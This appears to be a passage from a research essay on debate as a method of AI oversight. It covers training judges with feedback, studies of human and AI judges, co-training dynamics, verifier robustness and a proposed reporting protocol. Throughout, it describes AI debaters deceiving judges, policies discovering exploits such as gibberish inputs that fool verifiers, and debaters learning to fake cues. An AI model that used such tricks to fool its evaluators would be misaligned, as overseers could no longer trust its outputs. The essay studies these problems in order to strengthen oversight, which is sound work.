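One wrong verdict can hide a decisive argument. Suppose the correct answer is "yes" only if one of 40 arguments proves it, and each debate tests two. Twenty debates test them all, and debaters that alternate between predicting "yes" and "no" make ten mistakes. If the verifier may wrongly dismiss the proof up to five times, the debaters have to test each argument six times, which takes 120 debates and leads to 60 mistakes. Lechner and colleagues prove that no learning strategy can avoid this kind of growth in mistakes in such cases, and that a randomised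 cooperative strategy can limit the expected number of mistakes to 16*kd*.

These are worst-case results for a fixed verifier. The theory doesn't cover a co-trained judge, whose decision rule would change while the debaters were still learning it.

### What each argument needs

The case for the truth needs several conditions to hold at once, and a deceiver may benefit if any of them fails.

| | Truth has the advantage if | A deceiver may have the advantage if |
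|---|---|---|
| Finding the flaw | An honest debater can locate an error in every false argument | Some errors are too well hidden for either debater to find |
| Length of the debate | The honest case fits within the limit | The honest side runs out of turns or words |
| The judge | It follows valid refutations and resists false ones | Some kind of lie survives every reply |
| Retraining | The judge meets enough varied deceivers for checking to work better than recognising a style | It meets one style at a time, or one style gives most lies away |
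| Learning from verdicts | Debaters test weak arguments, and the judge rarely errs | Refutable arguments go unchallenged, or wrong verdicts hide decisive ones |

Whether the conditions hold depends on the task. The reading-comprehension debates came close to meeting the first three, because the debaters had the story in front of them and could settle many disputes with a short, verified quotation. Kirchner and colleagues' smallest verifiers didn't meet the third, since they couldn't follow even clear solutions. On research questions, where a correct argument may be long and rest on expert intuition, the first two conditions are the most doubtful. Retraining the judge doesn't help an honest debater find a flaw in such an argument.

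## Training human judges with feedback on their verdicts

Researchers can try to train human judges by revealing the correct answer after each debate. Bowman's *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness* outlines a plan in which people judge debates on questions with known answers and then find out whether they were right, while the AI debaters learn from the judges' confidence through reinforcement learning. Bowman also asks whether human judges have blind spots that training can't remove.

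Human judges who get feedback on their verdicts may learn a shortcut, as a retrained verifier may. For example, a judge who is told that they wrongly trusted a confident debater might just stop trusting that debater instead of checking the next argument more carefully.

### Improvement without any arguments to judge

In *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022), 194 crowdworkers chose between two answers to a question about a long story. They could look at the story for only 90 seconds. In one condition they saw nothing else, in a second they also saw short quotations picked by professional writers, and in a third they saw the quotations and an argument for each answer. Workers earned 15 cents per question plus 40 cents for each correct answer, and they learned immediately whether they were right.

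The quotations made workers more accurate, but the arguments did not. Among workers who answered at least 50 questions in a condition, accuracy rose by about four percentage points between the first ten questions and the last ten. The rise was similar in all three conditions, so learning to assess arguments can't be the main explanation. Workers may have become better at searching a story under time pressure. Every worker received feedback, so the experiment can't show whether feedback contributed to the improvement.

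In a follow-up survey of 91 workers, 21 said they had ignored the arguments, either from the start or after finding them too misleading. This didn't make them noticeably more or less accurate. Ignoring an unreliable source is reasonable, but a judge who does so gives the debaters no reason to improve their arguments.

### Learning when to abstain

*Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues, 2022) describes a second experiment, which added a rebuttal to each argument. The researchers hired 32 freelancers for a pilot and kept the 16 who performed best. Judges had up to five minutes for each judgement and used a slider to show which answer they favoured and how strongly. They could abstain by choosing the middle. Their bonus depended on both correctness and confidence.

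In the pilot, judges waited days to learn how they had done. In the main experiment, they saw their bonus after the second judgement on each question. The researchers hoped this faster feedback would help judges match their confidence to their accuracy, but judges were still more confident than expected in the first two rounds. In a survey, several said they avoided abstaining because they disliked appearing indecisive or thought the task was to pick an answer.

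The researchers then changed the bonuses so that abstaining paid best for judges who were less than 75% sure, up from 60%. They also reminded judges that abstaining was far better than being wrong. The table shows the judgements made after the rebuttals, or at the same point for judges who saw no arguments.

| | Abstained, old bonuses | Abstained, new bonuses | Correct when they answered, old bonuses | Correct when they answered, new bonuses |
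|---|---|---|---|---|
| Story and quotations | 7.7% | 19.6% | 81.0% | 83.0% |
| Story, quotations and arguments | 7.1% | 22.0% | 77.7% | 82.9% |

Judges abstained much more often, but neither the arguments nor the new bonuses significantly changed how often they were right when they did answer. The judges also had more experience by then, but the increase in abstentions isn't evidence that feedback taught them caution, because the bonuses and the reminder could explain all of it. Keeping the best half of the pilot group also makes learning harder to detect. Some of those 16 judges had probably been lucky, so their scores would tend to fall afterwards even if their skill improved slightly.

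### Experienced judges and their tips

In *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts*, a 2023 study by Michael and colleagues, debate did help judges, who were right in 84% of debates and 74% of consultancies. The 19 participants, who included 12 members of New York University's debate team and six of the researchers, took turns as debaters and judges. Judges couldn't read the story being discussed, but they could question the debaters and decide when to stop.

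Participants earned an hourly wage whatever their results, but a leaderboard ranked judges by their average score:

$$
S = \log_2 p - 0.05\,t
$$

Here *p* is the probability the judge gave to the correct answer and *t* is the number of times the judge prolonged the debate. Judges saw the correct answer as soon as they finished. Michael and colleagues gave this feedback because they wanted to see how well people could debate and judge after adjusting to each other, and they had time for only a limited number of debates. They point out that such feedback may not be available when people use debate in practice.

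Even with this feedback, when judges were at least 95% confident in a verdict, they were right only 88% of the time. The scoring rule gave them little reason to correct this overconfidence. A judge who is right 88% of the time but reports 95% loses an average of only 0.054 points per debate, about the same as the penalty for one extra round. The study doesn't compare judges' early and late verdicts, so their calibration may have been improving.

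The researchers also held regular group sessions to review debates that had gone wrong. Some of the advice would be useful against any opponent, such as presenting a consultant with the best case for the other answer and seeing how it responds. Other tips exploited the weaknesses of GPT-4, which served as the AI debater. One was to ask it for a summary of the whole story, because it might give away the correct answer while defending the wrong one. Another was to distrust arguments with few quotations, since GPT-4 was bad at presenting the evidence in a misleading way.

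Judges rejected 87% of the wrong answers that GPT-4 defended as a consultant, but only 60% of those that people defended. Judges could have learned GPT-4's habits, or its lies could have been easier to spot from the start.

Participants might also have recognised each other, because the same people met repeatedly and could see who had taken part once they completed a feedback form. Before revealing the other participants' identities, the form asked them to guess who they were. Comparing judges' accuracy in debates where they guessed right with those where they guessed wrong would give some indication of whether recognising a debater helped, but the study doesn't report this comparison.

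Changes during the project make it even harder to measure learning. Debates began in February 2023 and consultancies in June, AI debaters joined in July, and the group of participants also changed. Many participants had months of practice with debates before they judged consultancies, so general experience probably doesn't explain why they did better in debate, though they had less practice with consultancy itself. The difference remained just significant (*p* = 0.049) after the researchers controlled for who was judging. Judges also varied in skill, and the better half were right in at least 90% of human debates. Khan and colleagues, however, found less variation between judges in debate than in consultancy.

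### People and AI models judging a single debate

The largest of these studies, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026), measured how a debate changes a judge's mind and did not try to train the judge. It analysed verdicts from 507 people. Each person judged only one debate or consultancy, so feedback could not have improved a later verdict.

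The questions were about ten scientific and technological developments, such as supersonic aircraft and images of black holes. About half the participants started with a correct general belief about the topic. Participants chose between two specific statements, read Claude Opus 4.5's arguments for both, then chose again. In the deliberation conditions, they then discussed the question with other people or with two AI models. For the voting results, the researchers combined individual verdicts into group decisions afterwards.

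| Human judges | Correct before | Correct after debate or consultancy | Correct after discussion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debate | 41.3% | 57.6% | |
| Consultancy | 51.3% | 48.8% | |
| Debate, then discussion with people | 52.0% | 63.0% | 62.2% |
| Debate, then discussion with AI models | 50.5% | 54.3% | 57.1% |
| Majority vote | 43.1% | 62.5% | |
| Vote weighted by confidence | 45.8% | 65.3% | |

The 16-point gain in the first row was statistically significant but may overstate the effect. The percentages are consistent with a group of 92 people, of whom 38 were right before the debate and 53 afterwards. Random guessing gives 50%, so this group started unusually low, and part of its gain could have come from guessing again. This is less of a concern for the people who went on to hold a discussion. They started near 50% and had reached 63% before the discussion began, although this gain was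 not significant after correction for multiple comparisons.

Most of the improvement in the voting results also came from the debates. Individual judges averaged 61.3% accuracy after reading a debate. A simple majority vote added about one point to this, and a weighted vote added about four. If three people each have a 61% chance of being right and make independent mistakes, a majority vote should be right 66% of the time. The simple vote fell short of that, which suggests that the judges shared some mistakes. Verdicts given with at least 85% confidence were right 75% of the time, so the judges' confidence was informative but too high.

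The results for AI judges were more varied than the paper's title implies. Without instructions about what to believe, GPT-5.2 improved from 84.9% to 90.4%, while the much smaller Gemma-3-4B fell from 72.3% to 47.5%. Claude Sonnet 4's fall from 85.3% to 79.0% was not significant. Many models already had the facts, so a debate could add little. When Carro and colleagues told models to start from a particular belief, which was false in half the cases, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro improved significantly.

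Discussion could make panels of AI judges worse. Three copies of Claude Sonnet 4 were right 49.0% of the time before discussion and 44.0% after a discussion that had to end in agreement. When they didn't have to agree, copies in the minority abandoned a correct answer 25.8% of the time and corrected a wrong one 17.7% of the time. Seven-member panels that mixed different models and assigned personas improved from 58.3% to 64.3% through discussion. None of the judges, human or AI, had practised with feedback, so the study doesn't show whether training would help either kind.

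### Lessons from training people to detect lies

Psychologists have run more controlled experiments on a related skill, detecting deception. *Effectiveness of Deception Detection Training* (Driskell, 2012) combined such experiments and found that training had a medium-sized benefit on average (conventionally about half a standard deviation). *Does Training Improve the Detection of Deception?* (Hauch, Sporer and colleagues, 2016) combined 30 studies with control groups and found a smaller benefit, 0.33 standard deviations.

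Training helped people recognise lies (0.42 standard deviations) but barely changed how well they recognised true statements (0.06). If it had only made them more suspicious, they would have become worse at recognising true statements, so they seem to have learned something about lies. Training based on the content of what people said worked best, while feedback had only a small effect. Telling debate judges whether their verdicts were right may therefore be one of the weaker ways to train them. The group sessions on misjudged debates were closer to content-based training, because participants discussed what to look for.

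An average over studies doesn't show how much of the gain carries over to new liars and topics, since people can improve because the lies in the test resemble those they practised on. Debaters in reinforcement learning also practise constantly against the trained judges, which liars in psychology experiments usually can't do.

### Why rising accuracy is hard to interpret

People see few labelled debates. The 19 participants in the 2023 study judged 154 debates between people, about eight each. Suppose a judge considers ten habits of speech unrelated to the truth, such as opening with a quotation. Each habit has a 14% chance of pointing to the correct answer in at least six of eight debates. If the habits are independent, there is a 79% chance that at least one will look this reliable. After 40 debates, the chance that any of the ten points to the correct answer at least 75% of the time falls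 to about 1%. *Empirical Progress on Debate*, a talk on this research, predicts that debate will need much more human feedback, with investment comparable to that in RLHF.

As judges see more debates, they learn how the interface works and where to look for evidence, but they also get tired and may start to skim. These effects can offset each other, so a judge whose accuracy stays steady may still have learned something.

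Judges may also learn the base rate, meaning how often the answers they see are correct. This matters little when exactly one of two answers is correct and the order is random. In generator–critic debate, however, a judge accepts or rejects one solution, and most solutions may be correct. In a hypothetical example, 80% of the practice solutions are correct.

| | Before feedback | After feedback |
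|---|---|---|
| Accepts a correct solution | 70% | 90% |
| Accepts a wrong solution | 40% | 70% |
| Accuracy when 80% of solutions are correct | 68% | 78% |
| Accuracy when 50% of solutions are correct | 65% | 60% |

The judge has become more lenient and appears ten points more accurate during practice, but its accuracy on an even mix of correct and wrong solutions has fallen by five points.

Debaters may adapt too. In the 2023 study, they could see a judge's comments and changing probabilities, so a debater who faced the same judge repeatedly could learn what that judge found convincing. This could hide an improvement in the judge. Honest debaters who learned to explain their case better could also raise accuracy even if the judge had not improved.

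### A trial that could separate the explanations

A randomised trial could give feedback to some judges and not others, then test both groups on debaters they have never met. Recorded debates would prevent the debaters from adapting to either group.

1. The researchers prepare debates from two sets of debaters with noticeably different styles. For half the people in each group, the first set is familiar and the second new, and for the rest it is the other way round. One set being easier to judge then can't produce a false result.
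2. Everyone judges 40 practice debates by familiar debaters. The feedback group learns the correct answer after each verdict. The other group spends the same time reviewing the debate without learning the answer. Both receive their accuracy bonuses only after the final test.
3. Everyone then judges 60 more debates without feedback. Twenty feature familiar debaters on new questions, 20 feature new debaters on the same kind of question, and 20 feature new debaters on an unfamiliar subject. The order is random, so that fatigue affects all three kinds equally.
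4. The researchers also include some questions with quotations but no arguments, to check whether any improvement depends on the debate.

Let *G* be the feedback group's accuracy minus the other group's accuracy on a given kind of debate. Practice and fatigue should affect both groups about equally, so they should largely cancel out of *G*.

| Result | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| *G* is similar for familiar and new debaters | Feedback taught a skill that carries over |
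| *G* is positive for familiar debaters but near zero for new ones | Judges learned particular debaters' habits |
| *G* is near zero, but both groups improved during practice | Practice helped and feedback added little |
| *G* is equally large without arguments | Judges learned about the task, not about assessing arguments |

For debates about a single solution, the researchers would also need to change the share of correct solutions between practice and test, and report separately how often judges accept correct and wrong solutions. This would reveal whether a judge had learned only how often solutions were correct during practice.

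The trial would have to be much larger than the 2023 study. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of *g* standard deviations at the usual 5% significance level, each group needs about

$$
n = \frac{2\,(1.96 + 0.84)^2}{g^2}
$$

people. An effect of 0.33, the average in the larger lie-detection analysis, requires 144 people per group. If feedback alone has an effect of only 0.2, the number rises to 392. Nineteen people divided into two groups could reliably reveal only a difference of about 1.3 standard deviations. A third group could discuss the reasons for its mistakes as well as learning the answers, which would test whether debate judges also benefit more from guidance on content.

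Recorded debates can't show how the trained judges would cope with debaters that adapt to them. A follow-up could train one model to imitate the feedback group's verdicts and another to imitate the other group's, then optimise debaters against each model. Both groups would judge the new debates without further feedback. If the feedback group lost its advantage on debates from the debaters optimised against its model, its training had probably taught it to rely on cues that debaters can learn to fake.

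## Measuring progress when the judge is also changing

The trial proposed above tests human judges on recorded debates, so the debaters stay the same while the judges learn. In co-training, both change, and a judge's accuracy depends on the debaters it faces as well as on its own skill. If accuracy stays at 75% throughout a run, the judge and the debaters may have improved at the same rate, stopped learning, or cycled through the same few tricks and countermeasures.

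Researchers who evolve competing robots have the same problem. Simione and Nolfi (2019), in *Long-Term Progress and Behavior Complexification in Competitive Co-Evolution*, point out that a score can stay flat whether both sides are stagnating or both are improving, and that it may rise only because the opponents have become worse. The biologist Leigh Van Valen named this effect after the Red Queen in *Through the Looking-Glass*, who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

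### Two runs with the same accuracy curve

The next two tables use invented numbers for illustration. In each run, the developer saves the judge and the debater at three points in training, then tests each saved judge on each saved debater. The debater always defends wrong answers against the same honest opponent, so lower judge accuracy means a stronger debater.

| Progress: judge accuracy (%) | Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Debater 3 |
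|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 75 | 60 | 50 |
| Judge 2 | 85 | 75 | 62 |
| Judge 3 | 90 | 84 | 75 |

| Cycling: judge accuracy (%) | Debater 1 | Debater 2 | Debater 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge 1 | 75 | 55 | 90 |
| Judge 2 | 90 | 75 | 55 |
| Judge 3 | 55 | 90 | 75 |

An ordinary training curve records only the diagonal, where each judge is paired with the debater from its own stage of training. The diagonal is 75, 75, 75 in both tables. In the progress table, each new judge does better against every debater, and each new debater is harder for every judge. In the cycling table, judge 3 has learned to handle debater 2 but can no longer handle debater 1. Debater 3 fools judge 2, but judge 1 would have caught it 90% of the time.

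As in the earlier example with rated checkpoints, comparing only neighbours would suggest steady progress in both runs. Pairing the earliest and latest checkpoints shows that one run is cycling. In the other run, judge 3 scores 90% against debater 1, and judge 1 scores 50% against debater 3. In the cycling run, those scores are 55% and 90%.

Simione and Nolfi found both patterns in simulated predator and prey robots that evolved for 150,000 generations. A predator's score depended on how quickly it caught the prey. With their new algorithm, the last predators scored about 0.25 against prey of their own generation but 0.6 against prey from generation 10,000. The predators had therefore improved a great deal, even though scores between contemporaries stayed relatively stable. With an ordinary algorithm, the robots did no better against ancient opponents than against recent ones.

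The new algorithm trained ten robots at a time against ten opponents, then ranked them against all 80 and dropped those that had improved only against the ten. A developer could likewise keep an update to a judge only if the judge also remains accurate against debaters outside the latest training batch.

### Games between checkpoints

In *Skill Rating for Generative Models*, Olsson, Bhupatiraju and colleagues (2018) built tables like these for generative adversarial networks, where a discriminator judges a generator's fakes. They saved 20 versions of each network from one training run and played the discriminators against the generators. Every game included real images, so that a discriminator couldn't earn a high rating by calling everything fake. A debate tournament likewise needs to include correct answers, so that a judge can't earn a high rating by rejecting every answer.

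A full tournament between 20 judges and 20 debaters has 400 pairings. Olsson and colleagues reduced the number of pairings by using a chess-style skill rating, which still ranked the generators well when they left out games between distant checkpoints. Leaving out those games is risky if the players may be cycling. The cycling table looks like steady improvement without its two far corners, judge 1 against debater 3 and judge 3 against debater 1. A rating fitted to the other seven cells would predict that judge 3 is right about 96% of the time against debater 1, but the true figure is 55%.

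Counting wins can also hide a weakness. *Competitive Coevolution through Evolutionary Complexification* (2011) gives an example in which a strategy that defeats 499 of 500 opponents ranks above one that defeats 498, even if the first loses to the second. The paper recommends a *dominance tournament*, in which a new champion counts as progress only if it beats every earlier champion that passed the same test. This takes far fewer games than a full tournament.

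Kenton and colleagues could not tell from a stable win rate whether the players in their generator–critic debates were still learning, so they ran games between checkpoints. In the version that limited criticism to 100 words, they paired each checkpoint with opponents from the same point in training, from 5% earlier and from 5% later. Later critics did better against a given generator for roughly the first 25% of training, and later generators won more often against a given critic until about 40%. After that, neither player gained consistently, and the researchers saw no clear cycling.

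The late results are reasonable evidence against cycling. If the players had only been adapting to each other's latest strategies, each new checkpoint should have kept gaining on its neighbours, as in the cycling table. A very fast cycle could still look flat at 5% intervals. The early gains are more ambiguous, since a slow cycle would also produce them, but the generator's accuracy rose over the same period and levelled off at about the same point. Testing the final players against some of the earliest ones would check for cycling more directly.

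The judge was fixed in all these games. If the judge also trains, the generator's win rate could also rise because the judge has become more lenient. To separate these explanations, a developer would need a generator-by-critic table for each judge checkpoint. Having every checkpoint judge the same debates would show whether the judge's standards had shifted.

With 20 checkpoints of each player, adding this third axis raises the number of combinations from 400 to 8,000. Five checkpoints of each give a more manageable 125. The debates don't have to be rerun for each judge, because every judge can read the same transcripts. With 400 questions, the 25 generator–critic pairs would produce 10,000 debates, and the five judges would give 50,000 verdicts. If each verdict combined eight votes, as in the Gemini experiments, that would be 400,000 votes.

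### What other measures can show

Testing the judge on a fixed set of old debates takes less work. The transcripts never change, so a clear drop in accuracy means that the judge has lost an ability it once had. On debates by debater 1, the three judges score 75, 85 and 90 in the progress table and 75, 90 and 55 in the cycling table. A developer who stopped testing after the second checkpoint would have preferred the cycling judge, because it scored higher at that point. A steady rise shows only that the judge handles old debaters better, because the set contains nothing that later debaters have learned.

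A fixed judge that takes no part in training can show whether debaters' gains depend on the quirks of their training judge. But it may share some of those quirks, as GPT-4.1 did when it rewarded a policy trained against other judges. A fixed measure can also become uninformative as the outputs change. When Olsson and colleagues trained a generator to draw apples, one standard measure gave its best score to the untrained network. Another stopped improving at step 1,300, although the drawings kept getting better.

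Researchers can also test players against unfamiliar opponents, which neither player has influenced. *Digital Red Queen* (2026) evolved programs to fight each other in the computer game Core War, and measured each program's *generality* as the share of 317 human-written opponents that it defeated or tied. For debate, it would be easier to use opponents from a separate training run, as Simione and Nolfi suggest. Debaters trained from a different random seed may have found other ways to fool a judge, though they will probably share some habits if they start from the same model.

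None of these opponents adapts to the judge under test. Kirchner and colleagues therefore froze each verifier and counted how many steps it took to train a new attacker to exploit it. They regard perfect soundness as unrealistic for both models and people, and aim for a low rate of false acceptances after limited optimisation. The number of steps can rank judges that face the same attack, but it also depends on the attacker's starting weights, learning rate and reward, and on what counts as success.

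An attack may fail because the attacker is weak, even if the judge is not robust. Kim and Lee ended their ordinary prover–verifier run after the sneaky prover had fallen short for eight epochs (passes through its training problems). The verifier may have become robust, or that prover may have stopped learning. Attacking the same verifier with several new provers would help show which happened.

A library of known exploits gives quicker results. *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025) tested mathematics verifiers with inputs ranging from gibberish to adversarial opening phrases. A policy had discovered two of these attacks, gibberish and empty symbols, during reinforcement learning. The trained verifier had become more vulnerable to such patterns over time, and the paper argues that developers should test robustness as well as accuracy. A library can be run on every checkpoint, but it can't test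 for exploits that haven't been found yet.

Best-of-*n* selection on balanced samples, half correct and half wrong, tests for exploits among the answers a model already writes. Rare exploits are much more likely to appear when *n* is large. If one wrong solution in 1,000 fools the judge completely, a set of 16 solutions has a 0.8% chance of containing one, while a set of 2,560 has a 72% chance. The test cannot detect exploits that only further training would produce. It also measures how the judge ranks solutions, so it can miss a judge that ranks them well but accepts far too many wrong ones.

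Reporting false acceptance and false rejection rates separately would reveal that problem. Suppose half the solutions are correct, and a judge accepts 80% of the correct ones and 30% of the wrong ones. After more training, it accepts 55% and 5%. Its accuracy is 75% both times, and its MCC rises only from 0.50 to 0.55. But it now rejects 45% of correct solutions, up from 20%, which could be an early sign that a critic has learned to exploit it. Both rates are also needed to interpret attacks, because a judge can avoid accepting any wrong answers by rejecting everything.

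The correctness of the final answers doesn't depend on the judge, so it can't show whether the judge is still sound. In the MATH experiments, the generator kept improving while its judge deteriorated. A lucky guess also counts as correct.

### When the evaluation set guides training

All these tests lose value once a developer uses them to make decisions. Suppose 20 checkpoints all have a true accuracy of 75%, and the developer tests each one on 400 new debates. Each measured score will typically be off by about two points. If those errors are independent, the best of the 20 will score about 79% on average, four points above its true accuracy. This happens even though the developer never trained on the test debates, because picking the highest score also picks the luckiest checkpoint. Anil and colleagues' visual search results came from the best checkpoint of the best run, so they may be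 somewhat inflated for the same reason.

Training a judge on the archived debates used to test it does more damage. Simione and Nolfi describe earlier experiments in which robots evolved against an archive of all past champions. The robots steadily improved against the archive but ended up less effective than robots that had evolved without it, because they had adapted to a limited collection of opponents. Replaying old debates in training can have the same effect on a judge if the archive is too uniform. Once a judge has trained on those debates, a high score on them no longer shows that it can handle debates it hasn't seen.

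If a developer finds that a judge accepts gibberish and then trains it to reject gibberish, the judge should pass that test next time whether or not it has become harder to fool in general. This is a sensible repair, but the developer needs different attacks to measure its wider effect. A developer can use one set of questions and opponents for routine decisions and hold back another until the experiment is over.

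### Stopping a search before errors accumulate

Reuse also causes trouble after training, when a generator keeps proposing answers until a verifier accepts one. The longer the search runs, the more chances the generator has to find an answer that only looks right. *Valid Stopping in Adaptive Generator-Verifier Loops* (Hegazy, Jordan and Dieuleveut, 2026) gives an acceptance rule that limits this risk, even if the generator adapts to every score it receives.

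The rule compares the verifier's latest scores, *w*, with its scores in past runs whose correct labels are known. Let *L*(*w*) estimate how much more likely these scores are for a correct proposal than for a wrong one. If *m* past runs had a wrong proposal at the same round, with scores *w*₁ to *w*ₘ, the evidence for the new proposal is

$$
E = \frac{(m+1)\,L(w)}{L(w) + \sum_{i=1}^{m} L(w_i)}
$$

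If the new proposal is also wrong, its scores come from the same distribution as the others, so *E* averages at most 1. A large value is therefore evidence that the proposal is correct. For a run of *T* rounds with an equal error budget for each, the rule finds the largest number *k* for which at least *k* proposals satisfy

$$
E \ge \frac{T}{\alpha \lambda k}
$$

and accepts those proposals. Here α is the error rate the developer will tolerate, and λ makes the rule more or less strict.

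With λ = 1, the rule is valid but very cautious. For a 50-round run and a 10% error rate, accepting a single proposal requires *E* to reach 500. But *E* can't exceed *m* + 1, which is only 101 with 100 past runs. Hegazy and colleagues use a second group of labelled runs to find a larger λ that still keeps errors within the limit.

The guarantee keeps the *false discovery rate*, the expected share of accepted proposals that are wrong, at or below α whenever the search stops, up to a chosen number of acceptances. If the search stops at the first acceptance, α limits the probability that this answer is wrong. The guarantee holds on average over runs. It doesn't limit how many correct answers are rejected, since a rule that accepts nothing also meets it.

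The method needs a correct label for every round of every past run. In a synthetic test, Hegazy and colleagues used 100 runs to calculate the evidence and 500 to choose λ, all of 50 rounds, for a total of 30,000 labels. With a 10% limit, the average error rate was 8.2%. In a protein-design test, they used 199 runs for the evidence and 100 for λ, all of 30 rounds, for a total of 8,970 labels. These labels came from AlphaFold 3, a compute-intensive structure-prediction model that served as the ground truth.

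The past runs must also come from the same process as the new one. The verifier may drift during a run, as it did in the synthetic test, as long as it drifted in the same way in past runs. Co-training doesn't meet this condition, because each update changes the models that produce the next debates. Treating a whole training run as one search would require hundreds of earlier training runs with labels throughout. The method is better suited to a finished generator and judge, and retraining either one would require new labelled runs.

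### A minimal reporting protocol

A co-training experiment on questions with known answers could report the following without much extra training.

1. **A full checkpoint table.** Save the judge and debaters at five or more points, including the start and the end, and test every judge on every set of debaters. Use the same unseen questions throughout. With 400 questions, the 95% margin of error is about four percentage points per cell.
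2. **Counts behind each cell.** For judges that accept or reject solutions, give the numbers of true and false acceptances and rejections. Readers can then calculate accuracy and MCC and see which kind of error has changed.
3. **Answer accuracy and reward.** Plot both for every checkpoint. If the experimenter assigned the answers, report win rates against a fixed group of opponents instead.
4. **Outside players.** Test the judges on debaters from a separate run, and the debaters on a judge from another model family.
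5. **New attacks.** Train several attackers from scratch against frozen copies of the first and last judges, with the same budget. State what counted as success, and report failures as "no exploit found within the budget".
6. **A fixed-judge comparison.** Repeat the run with a frozen judge that received the same number of labels beforehand, and report the computing power each version used.
7. **Every use of the test data.** List which tests influenced training, settings or the choice of checkpoint. Report the last checkpoint as well as the best one, and give final results on questions and opponents that influenced none of these decisions.
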